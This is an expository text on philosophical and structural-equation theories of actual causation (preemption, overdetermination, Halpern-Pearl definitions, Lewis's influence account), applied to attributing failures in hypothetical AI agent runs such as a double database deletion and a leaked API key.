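Philosophers don't agree on what "early" and "late" preemption mean. *A Regularity Theoretic Approach to Actual Causation* (Baumgartner 2013) distinguishes two usages. In the one that goes back to Lewis, preemption is late if the effect cuts off the backup process. In the other, nothing interrupts the backup process in late preemption, and it merely fails to finish. Sarmiento and colleagues call this second kind *durative*, since it requires a process that takes time, such as a poison that is still working when someone shoots the victim. A more detailed model might include bleeding that keeps the poison from spreading. The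 shot would then interrupt the poison before the victim died, and the preemption would be early.

Bernstein has a more useful description for the midnight job, which did run on schedule. She calls such a process *late complete*, meaning that it runs its course but finishes after the effect has occurred. The choice between "early" and "late" matters little when judging the log, because on either label step 5's path to the failure stayed intact and step 2's did not.

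### The leak and the repeated command

In the leak case, the effect is the key's exposure at step 9. The two files provide different supports, nothing interrupts either path, and the first copy was in place before the second, so this is an asynchronous duplicative case.

The gap between steps 2 and 5 doesn't give step 2 a better claim to be the cause, because the upload came after both. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, show when a gap does matter. A village loses its drinking water if pollution in a lake reaches a threshold, and each of two factories discharges enough to reach it alone. If both start production together, their discharges duplicate each other. If one starts a few hours after the other, the village has already lost its water, so the earlier factory preempts the later one. The leak would be more like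 this second case if the agent had published the configuration file at step 3 and the test script at step 9. The key would have been public from step 3, and step 2 would look like the preempting step.

For the repeated command, both steps work through the same fact, that the folder is public, and step 2 established it first. On this typology, the case is one of trumping. The term comes from an example of Schaffer's, which Bernstein discusses at length. By a law of magic, the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog, Morgana casts the same spell at 18:00, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. According to Schaffer, both processes run to completion but only Merlin's spell is a cause, so the example is neither late preemption nor overdetermination.

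Bernstein denies that trumping is a separate kind of redundancy. She replaces the magic example with a safe that locks at midnight in response to the first lock command of the day. It receives one command at 06:00 and another at noon. If the circuitry selects the 06:00 command immediately and disables the later one, this is early preemption. If it keeps both and compares their timestamps at midnight, both processes reach the lock and either could have locked it. Bernstein counts this as asymmetric overdetermination, in which the rejected command is still a cause but has a lesser status. Sarmiento and colleagues treat trumping as a separate type, though they too place it closer to symmetric overdetermination than to preemption.

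The folder's type likewise depends on which model of its system is right. If the second command takes full effect although the folder is already public, the case is trumping. If the system ignores the second command, the case is early preemption by step 2. Sarmiento and colleagues note that trumping always becomes early preemption in a formalism where an event can't cause a fact that is already true. If the latest command always takes over, as in another of Bernstein's safes, the case is early preemption by step 5.

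### The two bridges

A story about a river shows how much the type can depend on the formalisation. A boat has to stop because bridge A has collapsed in front of it. Bridge B, a little further on, has collapsed too. Sarmiento and colleagues point out that the type depends on what makes the boat stop:

- If the boat stops because there is an obstacle in front of it, this is late preemption. The boat halts at bridge A and never reaches bridge B.
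- If it stops because the river is blocked, and the model has a separate fact for each bridge's blockage, the case is duplicative. It is synchronous or asynchronous depending on whether the bridges fell together.
- If the model has only the single fact "the river is blocked", the case is symmetric if the bridges fell together and trumping if they didn't.

The same story therefore produces five of the six types. It produces the sixth, early preemption, if the modeller doesn't allow the second collapse to block a river that is already blocked.

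The formalisations describe different mechanisms, so the choice between them isn't arbitrary. A captain who sails until something is in the way would stop later if only bridge B had fallen, whereas one who stays put on hearing that the river is closed would stop at the same time whichever bridge had fallen. Someone investigating an agent's run can often tell from the system's behaviour which formalisation fits. In the leak case, deleting the key from one file leaves it in the other, which is a good reason to give each file its own variable.

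### "Or" failures and "and" failures

Redundancy is easy to confuse with the opposite pattern, in which the failure needs both steps. The four runs distinguish them:

| Steps left in the run | "Or" failure | "And" failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Failure | Failure |
| Only $a$ | Failure | No failure |
| Only $b$ | Failure | No failure |
| Neither | No failure | No failure |

In an "or" failure no single correction helps, and in an "and" failure any single correction does.

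Researchers who diagnose language-model agents encounter both patterns. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, found that several interventions could each repair the same failed task. This can happen when a session contains several attempts, because every attempt has to go wrong for the session to fail. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise allows that several steps may each count as a decisive error and, like *ReCast*, takes the earliest. This convention suits an "and" failure, where correcting the earliest step prevents the failure, better than the deletion case, where it does not.

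When no single correction fully repairs a failed run, *DCFA* (2026), a method for finding the decisive error, selects the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. This can work if failure comes in degrees, but the database is either there at 08:00 or not. Correcting step 2 alone or step 5 alone does not reduce the failure at all, so the two steps tie.

Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, drop the requirement that correcting one step rescues the task. They count a step as failure-contributing if it is erroneous, no later step corrects the error, and the error contributes to the failure. Both copies of the key plausibly qualify. It is less clear whether the scheduled job in the deletion case does, because the definition doesn't specify what counts as contributing.

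The phrase "joint cause" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the steps needed each other to produce the failure, or that preventing the failure requires removing them together. *What caused what?* (2017) uses the first sense. It treats lightning and a dropped match as one joint cause of a forest fire if the fire needed both. If either was enough, it counts one or the other as the cause, with nothing to determine which. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the second sense, so the two are a joint cause if either was enough and separate causes if the fire needed both. The two copies of the key are a joint cause only in the second sense.

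### Redundancy among three or more steps

Suppose the agent in the leak case had put the key in three files. Whichever two copies were tested, the third would remain, so the key would still become public in all four runs. The pairwise test would find no redundancy, just as if the three steps were harmless.

This is an extreme case of a more general pattern. Suppose an email provider suspends any account that sends at least $k$ spam messages in a day, and the agent sends $n$ of them, with $n$ no smaller than $k$. Preventing the suspension requires removing

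$$n - k + 1$$

messages. If $k = 1$, this is an "or" failure and all $n$ messages have to go. If $k = n$, it is an "and" failure and removing any one message is enough. The four-run test detects redundant pairs only if the number of removals is exactly two, which means that $k = n - 1$. With five messages and a limit of three, it takes three removals, and the test finds nothing.

Sarmiento and colleagues deal with this by defining *indirect* overdetermination. Two steps are indirectly redundant if removing some set of other steps would make them redundant in the ordinary sense. In the email example, removing one message leaves four. Any two of those four then pass the test, because the account would still reach the limit if one of them were removed but not if both were.

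Dyrkolbotn defends similar reasoning about elections. Someone who voted for Donald Trump in a state he won comfortably can say that the vote contributed, since it would have been decisive if Trump had had less support there. A Trump voter in New York, which he lost, can't say this. That vote would be decisive only if some votes for his opponents had gone to him instead, and Dyrkolbotn doesn't allow that change. The definition of indirect overdetermination similarly allows the investigator to remove events but not to add them.

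Even so, the definition is too broad if the removed steps include a safeguard. Suppose the agent scheduled the midnight job at step 2, cancelled it at step 3 and deleted the database at step 5. Step 5 is now an ordinary but-for cause, and step 2 did no harm. But removing step 3 reactivates the job and makes steps 2 and 5 redundant, so both meet the definition of indirect redundancy in the actual run. The investigator should therefore leave protective steps in place.

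Unequal contributions cause a different difficulty. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Bob would have lived without Julie's dose but not without Jane's, so the two doses aren't redundant and the test doesn't flag Jane's. If Mary and Mia replace Julie and each give 99% of a lethal dose, Bob still dies if any one of the three women withholds her dose, but lives if any two do. Jane now belongs to two redundant pairs, although her action hasn't changed. Dyrkolbotn concludes that Jane contributed in both versions, because nothing blocked her poison. The same question arises when an agent fills a disk with files of different sizes.

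Searching for larger groups by brute force soon becomes impractical. A run of 50 steps contains 19,600 groups of three and more than $10^{15}$ groups of all sizes. Another method needs far fewer reruns. It removes many suspect steps at once until the failure disappears, then restores them one at a time, removing a step again only if the failure returns. As long as no restored step is protective, this takes at most one rerun per suspect step and ends with a group of removed steps where restoring any one of them would bring the failure back.

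The order in which steps are restored affects which group is left on the list of steps to remove. With three copies of the key, restoring the upload first leaves all three copies on the list, while restoring the copies first leaves only the upload. Both lists are correct, so an investigator who wants to know what to repair should probably try both orders.

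## Structural-equation definitions

The but-for test does not count step 5 of the deletion case as a cause, because the midnight job would have done the same damage. Roughly, Halpern and Pearl count a step as a cause if it passes the but-for test under some *contingency*, which is a setting of other variables in the causal model. Step 5 passes under the contingency that the agent never scheduled the job, since the database would then have survived without step 5.

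By the same reasoning, step 2 could also count as a cause, because the loss would have depended on the scheduled job if the agent had skipped the direct deletion. A workable definition must therefore exclude some contingencies. Halpern and Pearl published their original definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015. Each revision excludes more contingencies than the previous version.

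### The conditions

Let $X$ be the candidate cause, which can be one step or several, and let $x$ be its actual value. Let $\varphi$ be the failure, and let $[X \leftarrow x']\,\varphi$ mean that the failure would occur if an intervention set $X$ to $x'$. In every version, $X = x$ is a cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both happened.
- AC2: $\varphi$ depends on $X$ under a permitted contingency.
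- AC3: No smaller part of $X$ meets AC1 and AC2.

AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, "deleted the database and listed a directory" would count as a cause of the loss whenever "deleted the database" did.

The versions differ only in AC2. For the original version, the investigator divides the variables of the model into two groups, $Z$ and $W$, with $X$ in $Z$. The idea is that $Z$ holds the path from $X$ to the failure and $W$ holds everything off to the side, although the definition accepts any division that works. AC2 then requires an alternative value $x'$ and a setting $w$ of $W$ such that

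$$\text{(a)}\quad [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

$$\text{(b)}\quad [X \leftarrow x,\; W \leftarrow w,\; Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi \quad \text{for every subset } Z' \text{ of } Z$$

where $z^*$ stands for the actual values of the variables in $Z'$. The contingency is $W = w$, and it can give the variables in $W$ any values at all, including ones they never had in the run. Condition (a) is the but-for test under that contingency. Condition (b) checks that the contingency has not created a dependence that was never there. With the step back in place the failure has to return, and it has to return even if some variables on the path go back to their actual values.

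That check turned out to be too weak. Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample, in which one person loads a gun that a second person never fires, while a third person loads and fires a gun of their own. It is easy to adapt to an agent. Suppose the agent writes a deletion script ($A = 1$), never runs it ($B = 0$), and later deletes the database with a direct command ($C = 1$). The equation is

$$F = (A \land B) \lor C$$

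Writing the script did no harm, but the original version counts it as a cause because the loss depends on whether the script exists under the contingency that the agent runs the script and skips the direct command ($B = 1$, $C = 0$). *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) describes the original constraints on contingencies as too liberal for this reason.

The updated version therefore strengthens (b):

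$$\text{(b}^u\text{)}\quad [X \leftarrow x,\; W' \leftarrow w,\; Z' \leftarrow z^*]\,\varphi \quad \text{for every subset } W' \text{ of } W \text{ and } Z' \text{ of } Z$$

The failure must now return even when only part of the contingency is imposed. For the unused script, one such part sets $C = 0$ and leaves $B$ at its actual value of 0. The script then exists but nobody runs it, so the database survives and writing the script is not a cause.

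The modified version drops (b) altogether and tightens (a):

$$\text{(a}^m\text{)}\quad [X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w^*]\,\neg\varphi$$

Here $w^*$ stands for the actual values of the variables in $W$. A contingency can now only freeze some variables at the values they had in the run while the investigator changes $X$. Christopher Hitchcock's earlier account of active causal routes also freezes variables in this way. Condition (b) becomes unnecessary, because restoring $X$ while $W$ has its actual values reproduces the actual run, in which the failure occurred. Halpern bases the change on how people argue about such cases. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, they point out that her rock actually hit it and Billy's didn't.

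Every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, since an empty $W$ is always allowed. Halpern also proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause by itself under the other two. The converse fails, so a step can be a cause under the older versions without being part of any cause under the modified one.

The three versions of the definition also differ over joint causes. Under the original version, a cause is always a single event. *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach* (2013) illustrates this with two arsonists, either of whom could have burned down the forest alone. Each arsonist's act is a cause, so the two acts together fail the minimality condition. Halpern and Pearl believed that the updated version kept this property, but Halpern later showed that it doesn't. Joint causes are common under the modified version, and Halpern notes that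 what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause as he defines it.

The modified version also takes less work to apply. Suppose a model has $n$ variables besides the candidate step and the failure, with two values each. The modified version has $2^n$ contingencies, because each variable is either frozen or free. The original has $3^n$, because each variable is either in $Z$, in $W$ at 0, or in $W$ at 1, and each contingency then needs the further checks in (b). For the fine model of the deletion case, the numbers are 8 and 27, which are small enough to work through by hand. For 20 variables, they are about a million and 3.5 billion.

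### The deletion case

The fine model has $G = D$, $J = S \land \lnot G$ and $F = G \lor J$. As before, $S$ is scheduling the job at step 2, $D$ is the direct deletion at step 5, $G$ is the database being gone at 21:00, $J$ is the job deleting it at midnight, and $F$ is the database being gone at 08:00. Five settings are enough to work out the verdicts:

| Setting | $S$ | $D$ | $G$ | $J$ | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
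| As it happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without step 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Without step 5, with $J$ frozen at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without step 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Without either step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the modified version, step 5 is a cause of the database's loss. The midnight job deleted nothing in the actual run, so the investigator may freeze $J$ at 0, and removing step 5 then saves the database. Step 5 is also a cause under the older versions, which allow the same contingency. They also allow a more natural one, in which the agent never scheduled the job. The database is then lost with step 5 and survives without it.

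Step 2 is not a cause under the modified version, because the database is gone at 21:00 as long as $D$ is 1, and freezing other variables at their actual values can't change that. Step 2 is also not part of a joint cause. Removing both steps saves the database, but step 5 is a cause on its own, so the pair isn't minimal.

Excluding step 2 takes a longer argument under the older versions. The obvious contingency is that the agent skipped the direct deletion. The database then survives without step 2, which satisfies (a). With step 2, the midnight job deletes it, which meets part of (b). But (b) also requires the database to be lost when $J$ is returned to its actual value of 0, the same setting that makes step 5 a cause. With $J$ at 0 and no direct deletion, the database survives, so step 2 is not a cause.

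No other contingency makes step 2 a cause, because step 2 can affect the outcome only through $J$. If $J$ is in $W$, the contingency fixes its value, so step 2 makes no difference. If $J$ is in $Z$, then (a) requires a contingency in which the database still exists at 21:00, and returning $J$ to 0 still leaves the database intact.

The coarse model, $F = S \lor D$, has no variable for what the job did. The original and updated versions therefore count each step as a cause, under the contingency that the other didn't happen. The modified version doesn't allow that contingency, and holding one step at 1 keeps the database gone whatever happens to the other. Neither step is then a cause alone, but the pair is a joint cause. Both answers treat the steps alike, as any answer based on this model must. The modified version's answer is more cautious because it doesn't count step 2 as a cause by itself.

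If the agent deleted the database only because it saw the scheduled job ($D = S$), step 2 is a but-for cause and therefore a cause under all three versions. Step 5 is not a but-for cause here, but it is still a cause under all three versions, since freezing $J$ at 0 and removing step 5 saves the database as before.

### The leak case and the repeated command

In the leak case, $F = P \land (K_1 \lor K_2)$, where $P$ is publishing the files, $K_1$ is writing the key into one of them (step 2), and $K_2$ is writing it into the other (step 5). Publishing is a but-for cause, so it is a cause by itself under every version of the definition. Step 2 is also a cause by itself under the original and updated versions, because they allow the contingency in which the agent never wrote the second copy, and the leak then depends on step 2. The same argument works for step 5. The modified version holds the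 second copy in place, so removing the first does not prevent the leak, and the two key-writing steps are instead a joint cause.

Giving each published copy its own variable, $L_1$ and $L_2$, doesn't change this. Both copies became public, so there is no variable like $J$, whose actual value was 0, to freeze.

The modified version's list of causes is useful for repair here because its two entries, the upload alone and the two copies together, are the smallest sets of steps whose removal would have prevented the leak. This match holds whenever a model contains only independent steps and the failure, because freezing the other steps is then the same as leaving them in the run. The original version lists three separate causes, and it would list the same three if the leak had needed both copies, so a developer couldn't tell from that list whether fixing one file was enough.

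With more than two redundant steps, the lists differ even more. In the earlier email example, with five spam messages and a limit of three, each message is a cause under the original version. Under the modified version, any three messages form a joint cause, so there are ten joint causes, and each message belongs to six of them. This list correctly describes how the suspension could have been avoided, but it is an unwieldy answer to the question of what caused it.

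For the repeated command, the coarse model is $F = R_1 \lor R_2$, with one variable for each command to make the folder public. As in the coarse deletion model, the two commands are separate causes under the older versions of the definition and one joint cause under the modified version. The verdicts change when the model includes $C_2$, the earlier variable for whether the second command changed anything, which is 0 in the actual run. If $C_2$ is held at 0 and step 2 is removed, the folder stays private, so step 2 is a cause under every version. Step 5 is no longer a cause or part of one, for the same reason that step 2 isn't in the deletion case. If the system rewrites the setting with every command, the appropriate variable is instead whether the setting in force came from step 2, and by the same reasoning step 5 is the cause.

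### Verdicts that change with the variables

The repeated command example shows why critics distrust the definition. Without an extra variable, the definition treats steps 2 and 5 alike. Adding one variable to the model makes step 2 count as the cause, while adding a different one makes step 5 count instead. Halpern and Pearl accept that causal claims depend on a model, but that leaves open what stops a modeller from adding whichever variable gives the desired answer.

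McHugh (2024), in *Responses to the problem of overdetermination*, gives the example of an engineer who flips a switch that sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way, and hardly anyone would say that flipping the switch caused it to arrive. Under the definition, the flip is not a cause if a single variable represents which track the train took. But if each track has its own variable, the investigator can hold fixed that the train was not on the right-hand track and then undo the flip. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. The Suzy and Billy case relies on a similar move, since Billy's rock has to fly towards an intact bottle and somehow not hit it. McHugh asks why the train can't disappear mid-journey if the rock can disappear mid-flight.

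The same problem arises when an agent chooses between two equivalent tools and uses one to delete a database. If the causal model has a separate variable for whether each tool ran, the choice of tool counts as a cause of the loss, because when the investigator holds fixed that the other tool didn't run and changes the choice, nothing deletes the database.

Halpern and Pearl reply that separate variables represent the tracks as separate mechanisms, either of which could break down without the other. A modeller who uses separate variables takes seriously the possibility that the switch is set to a track that is out of order. Halpern also gives a second reply, based on the *normality* approach he developed with Hitchcock. The modeller ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and a contingency counts only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as the actual one. A contingency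 in which the train vanishes from a working track fails that requirement.

The normality requirement can also change the modified version's verdict on step 5. Under that version, the only way to show that step 5 is a cause is to imagine the midnight job running against an intact database and failing to delete it. If that is less normal than what happened, step 5 is no longer a cause on its own, and the two steps become a joint cause again. A modeller could count the failure as normal because scheduled jobs fail quite often, but then whether step 5 destroyed the database would depend on how reliable the scheduler is. The updated version avoids this problem because it can use the contingency that the agent never scheduled a job, which is normal. It is therefore probably the better choice for an investigator who wants to filter contingencies by normality.

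This also limits how much help we get from Halpern's result that, with normality taken into account, adding variables can't turn a single non-cause into a cause. Halpern proved it in 2014, before the modified version existed, and he assumed that it is abnormal for a new variable to depart from its equation. The modified version handles late preemption correctly only if a new variable does depart from its equation. Step 5 is only part of a cause in the coarse model, and it becomes a cause in the fine model because $J$ is 0 when its equation would make it 1.

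His construction, in which the verdict alternates as variables are added, shows what the normality assumption is meant to exclude. It starts with a harmless step $A$ and an unrelated failure. It then adds a variable $X$ that is actually 1, and stipulates that the failure would vanish if $A$ and $X$ were both 0. This changes none of the previously known relations, but it makes $A$ a cause under the contingency that $X$ is 0. The next variable, $Y$, copies $X$. Without $A$, the failure now vanishes only if $X$ and $Y$ are both 0; with $A$, it vanishes if they differ. The contingency must therefore set both to 0. But setting only $Y$ to 0 makes them differ, so the failure vanishes even with $A$ in place. This violates condition (b$^u$), so $A$ is again not a cause. Adding another such pair of variables repeats the cycle.

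A harder test comes from the leak case, where a fairly innocent-looking variable breaks a tie that should stand. Let $E$ be 1 if the key became public *only* through the test script, so that

$$E = L_2 \land \lnot L_1, \qquad F = L_1 \lor E$$

The key becomes public under exactly the same conditions as before. But $E$ is 0 in the actual run, so the investigator can hold it at 0 and remove the first copy, and the key no longer leaks. Step 2 is now a cause under every version of the definition, and step 5 is not part of any cause. A variable for "only through the configuration file" would reverse this result.

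Halpern discusses a forest fire model with the same structure, which has a variable for the match starting the fire without the lightning. He calls the resulting verdict a feature, because including that variable indicates that the modeller cares only about whether the fire was due to the lightning. That defence may be acceptable when somebody has asked such a narrow question, but it is a poor one in an investigation, where the question is which steps caused the leak and the answer shouldn't depend on which file got its own variable.

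A rule from Halpern and Hitchcock works better. They hold that different variables should not stand for logically related events, such as "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly", because some combinations of values would then make no sense. $E$ breaks this rule because, given what "only" means, it can't be 1 when $L_1$ is 1. The rule allows $J$, since the database could be gone at 21:00 and the job could still delete it at midnight if someone had restored it in between. It also allows $C_2$, because someone could have made the folder private again between the two commands.

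Halpern similarly requires that a modeller who adds a variable be able to intervene on it. This is easy for $J$, because one could disable the scheduler at 22:00. It is much harder to say how one could prevent the key from becoming public only through the test script while still letting it become public through that script. Halpern is less strict about this than the leak case suggests, though, because he accepts what he calls structuring variables, which help a modeller organise a causal story even if they correspond to nothing physical.

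Halpern and Hitchcock also suggest checking whether the verdict stops changing as more variables are added. If it does, that is a strong reason to accept the model reached at that point. In the deletion case, more detail about network traffic or disk operations would only lengthen the existing paths, so the fine model is a reasonable place to stop.

Adding variables to a model can also fix a wrong answer without changing the definition. In the unused-script example, let $V$ be 1 if the script deletes the database, with $V = A \land B$ and $F = V \lor C$. The original version now gives the right answer, because returning $V$ to its actual value of 0 undoes the contingency in which the agent ran the script. Halpern proves that added variables can repair the original version whenever it counts a single event as a cause and the updated version doesn't. He doesn't recommend relying on this repair,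 since the added variables can be unnatural and numerous. In automated software checks, for instance, the program's specification determines the variables, and nobody is there to add new ones.

### Contingencies that count too much

The unused script is one case in which a contingency gives importance to something that had none. Another, from Brad Weslake, involves a lamp with three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches are in the same position. One switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the pair at −1 turned the lamp on and the odd switch contributed nothing. The original and updated versions still count the odd switch as a cause, because if one of the other switches were moved to 1, the lamp would be on with the odd switch at 1 and off with it at 0. The modified version rules out this contingency, because the switch that it moves was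 actually at −1.

An unneeded antidote is a harder case. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin loses their nerve and never adds the poison. The drinker survives. According to the older versions, the antidote caused the survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. The modified version counts it only as part of a joint cause with the assassin's restraint, but that is still a larger role than most people would give it. Survival requires either no poison or an antidote, and both conditions hold. The two copies of the key have the same structure, so a definition based on the equations alone can't count both copies as causes while giving the antidote no causal role. It needs either normality or another variable, such as whether the antidote neutralised any poison.

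These examples favour restricting contingencies, but a case from Dyrkolbotn counts against restricting them too much. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one, though each could have given any amount. The original and updated versions count Jane's dose as a cause because, if Julie had given only half a lethal dose, Bob would have died with Jane's half and lived without it. The modified version does not count Jane's dose as a cause, because it must leave Julie's dose as it was, which kills Bob regardless of what Jane does. Nor does it count Jane's dose as part of a joint cause with Julie's, since removing Julie's alone would have saved him.

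Dyrkolbotn objects that nothing blocked Jane's poison, and also points out that, under the modified version, whether Jane's dose is a cause depends on what else Julie could have done. If Julie could only have given half a dose or a whole one, changing her dose alone would no longer save Bob, and Jane's dose would become part of a joint cause. The size of Jane's dose doesn't reliably indicate whether it is a cause either. If Jane had given 1% of a lethal dose and Julie 99%, Jane's dose would have been a but-for cause, yet under the modified version her half dose is not a cause when Julie gives a full one.

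The older versions are also sensitive to Julie's options, though. If she could have given only a whole dose or none, there is no contingency in which Jane's half makes a difference:

| Julie's options | Jane's half dose, original and updated versions | Jane's half dose, modified version |
|---|---|---|
| None or a whole dose | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Half or a whole dose | A cause | Part of a joint cause |
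| None, half or a whole dose | A cause | Not a cause |

So the complaint about alternatives applies to all three versions. The older ones have the advantage that giving Julie more options can only help to reveal Jane's contribution. Under the modified version, allowing Julie to give nothing hides a contribution that was visible when she had to give at least half a dose.

Halpern considers a similar case but doesn't claim to have the right answer. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the older ones, the smaller polluter is also a cause if the larger one could have dumped some intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. Halpern observes that the law would typically hold the smaller company partly responsible, and suggests leaving such cases to a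 separate measure of degrees of responsibility and blame.

In an agent's run, what each step could have done depends on how the investigator can edit the log. Suppose an agent writes a 50-gigabyte file at step 2 and starts a 100-gigabyte file at step 5, on a disk with 100 gigabytes free, and the disk fills up. If the investigator can only keep or delete whole steps, step 5 could have written everything or nothing, and no version of the definition counts step 2 as a cause. If the investigator can also change a file's size, the original and updated versions count step 2 as a cause, but the modified version doesn't, even though step 2 wrote half of the data that filled the disk.

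## Dependence-based accounts

David Lewis's 1973 paper *Causation* began the effort to define causation in terms of but-for dependence, and the Halpern-Pearl definitions continue it. Most of these accounts count a step as a cause if the failure depends on it, but they differ on what else can make a step a cause. Late preemption has been the hardest problem for them.

### Chains of dependence

Lewis originally proposed that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them and each event in the chain depends on the one before it. If the chain has only one link, this is the but-for test. Allowing longer chains lets the account handle early preemption.

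In one variant of the deletion case, step 5 issues a single command that cancels the midnight job and then deletes the database. Just after the cancellation, the delete instruction reaches the database server. Its arrival depends on step 5, and the failure at 08:00 depends on its arrival, because the cancelled job could no longer cause the failure. Step 5 is therefore a cause through a chain of two dependences, although it fails the but-for test.

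The second link relies on the rule against backtracking, which keeps the cancellation in place when we suppose that the instruction never arrived. Lewis's *Postscripts to "Causation"* also explains why the intermediate event has to fall within a certain gap, which here runs from the cancellation until midnight. An event before the cancellation is too early because the job could still replace it, and the database's absence after midnight is too late because the database would have been absent by then with or without step 5.

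In the deletion case itself, nothing cancels the job. The loss at 21:00 depends on step 5, but the failure at 08:00 doesn't depend on that loss, because without it the job would have deleted the database at midnight. For the same reason, the failure doesn't depend on the database's absence at any later time before midnight, and the database's absence after midnight doesn't depend on step 5. No chain of dependence links step 5 to the failure, so on this account step 5 is not a cause.

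Chains of dependence can also include too much. Suppose the agent used the command line only because its delete tool had failed. The loss of the database depends on the command, and the command depends on the tool's failure, so the failure counts as a cause of the loss, even though a working tool would have deleted the database sooner. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock 2001) discusses similar examples, including one in which a falling boulder makes a hiker duck and ducking saves the hiker's life. Hardly anyone would say that the boulder saved the hiker's life. Lewis accepted such results, arguing in *Causation as Influence* that historians routinely trace chains without checking whether the end depends on the beginning. Accepting them is a drawback in debugging, because the list of causes would include every error message that led the agent to the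 command it finally used.

### Fragile events and quasi-dependence

Lewis ignored late preemption for years because he thought there was an easy answer. Without step 5, the loss would have come at midnight instead of 21:00. If a loss at midnight is a different event from a loss at 21:00, the loss that actually occurred depends on step 5. Lewis calls an event "fragile" when it is treated this way.

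By 1986 Lewis thought this a bad solution. In his example, a man eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The dinner slows the poison and slightly changes his death, so if the death is fragile enough, the dinner is one of its causes. In the same way, if the agent ran a report at step 3 that slowed the server and delayed the deletion by two seconds, step 3 would be a cause of the loss. Even the preempted step could count as a cause, for instance if the scheduler held a lock that briefly delayed the direct deletion. Lewis concluded that this approach needs a strict standard to show that the loss depends on step 5 and a looser one to deny that it depends on the report, and he had no rule for when to switch.

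He turned instead to *quasi-dependence*. On this view, whether a process is causal should depend on the process itself and the laws of nature, not on its surroundings. An effect quasi-depends on an event if, in most other surroundings, a process just like the one connecting them would show ordinary dependence. On a server with no scheduled job, the direct deletion would run in the same way and the loss would depend on it, so step 5 is a cause.

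Step 2 would also destroy the database if it were the only deletion. But the job would then find and delete a database, whereas the actual job found nothing. Since the two processes don't match, step 2 is not a cause. An investigator can apply this idea by replaying each step alone in a copy of the system and comparing its log with the original. Comparing only the outcomes would not distinguish the steps, because both replays end with the database gone.

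Quasi-dependence counts both writing steps of the leak case as causes, because each copy reached the public just as it would have alone. Lewis abandoned the idea in 2000 because of trumping. When a major and a sergeant both shout the order to advance, the sergeant's order may run its full course, much as it would with no major present. Quasi-dependence then counts it as a cause, although Lewis held that the soldiers advanced only because of the major. If the folder's system fully processes both commands and gives priority to the later one, quasi-dependence also counts both as causes.

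### Influence

Lewis's replacement keeps the fragile-event strategy's insight that the loss would have happened later without step 5, which matters whether or not we call the later loss a different event. He credits L. A. Paul with an earlier version, on which an event is a cause if, without it, the effect would have happened later or not at all. Lewis generalises this to changes in the cause as well as in the effect. One event *influences* another if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations to the first would change whether, when or how the second happens. A cause is an event connected to the effect by a chain of influence.

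Let $t_5$ be the time of the direct deletion and $t_J$ the time that step 2 sets for the job. The database is lost at whichever comes first:

$$t_{\text{loss}} = \min(t_5, t_J)$$

| Direct deletion | Scheduled job | Database lost |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | Midnight | 21:00 (as it happened) |
| 20:30 | Midnight | 20:30 |
| 21:30 | Midnight | 21:30 |
| 21:00 | 23:30 | 21:00 |
| 21:00 | 00:30 | 21:00 |
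| 21:00 | 20:30 | 20:30 |

Moving the direct deletion by half an hour moves the loss by half an hour, while moving the job by half an hour doesn't affect the loss. This is the right asymmetry, but it may not hold for larger changes. In the last row, step 2 sets the job for 20:30 and the loss comes earlier, so step 2 also influences the loss unless a change of three and a half hours is too distant to count.

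Lewis gives no figure for the limit, and no single figure would work. Any limit below three hours gives the right verdict here, but if the job had been due at 21:05, the limit would have to be below five minutes. An investigator would have to set the limit by the gap between the two deletions, and anyone who knows that gap already knows which deletion came first.

Lewis also holds that influence comes in degrees, so step 5 can be much more of a cause than step 2. This works well when the two deletion times are far apart. With the job at midnight, moving the direct deletion an hour earlier or later moves the loss by an hour, while moving the job by an hour has no effect. With the job at 21:05, the contrast nearly disappears. Moving the direct deletion an hour earlier brings the loss forward by 60 minutes, but moving it an hour later delays the loss by only five. Moving the job an hour earlier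 brings the loss forward by 55 minutes. Lewis says that a backup that makes roughly as much difference as its rival is a joint cause. But it is hard to accept that the job jointly caused the loss when it ran at 21:05 and there was nothing left to delete.

Influence also needs an effect that can vary. The loss can happen earlier or later, but the staff's first query fails at 08:00 in every row of the table, so step 5 doesn't influence the failed query. A chain of influence through the loss doesn't help. If the loss had come half an hour earlier, or had been only partial and the job had removed the rest, the query would have failed in the same way. The account gets the deletion case right only if the investigator asks what caused the loss, not what caused the failure that the staff noticed.

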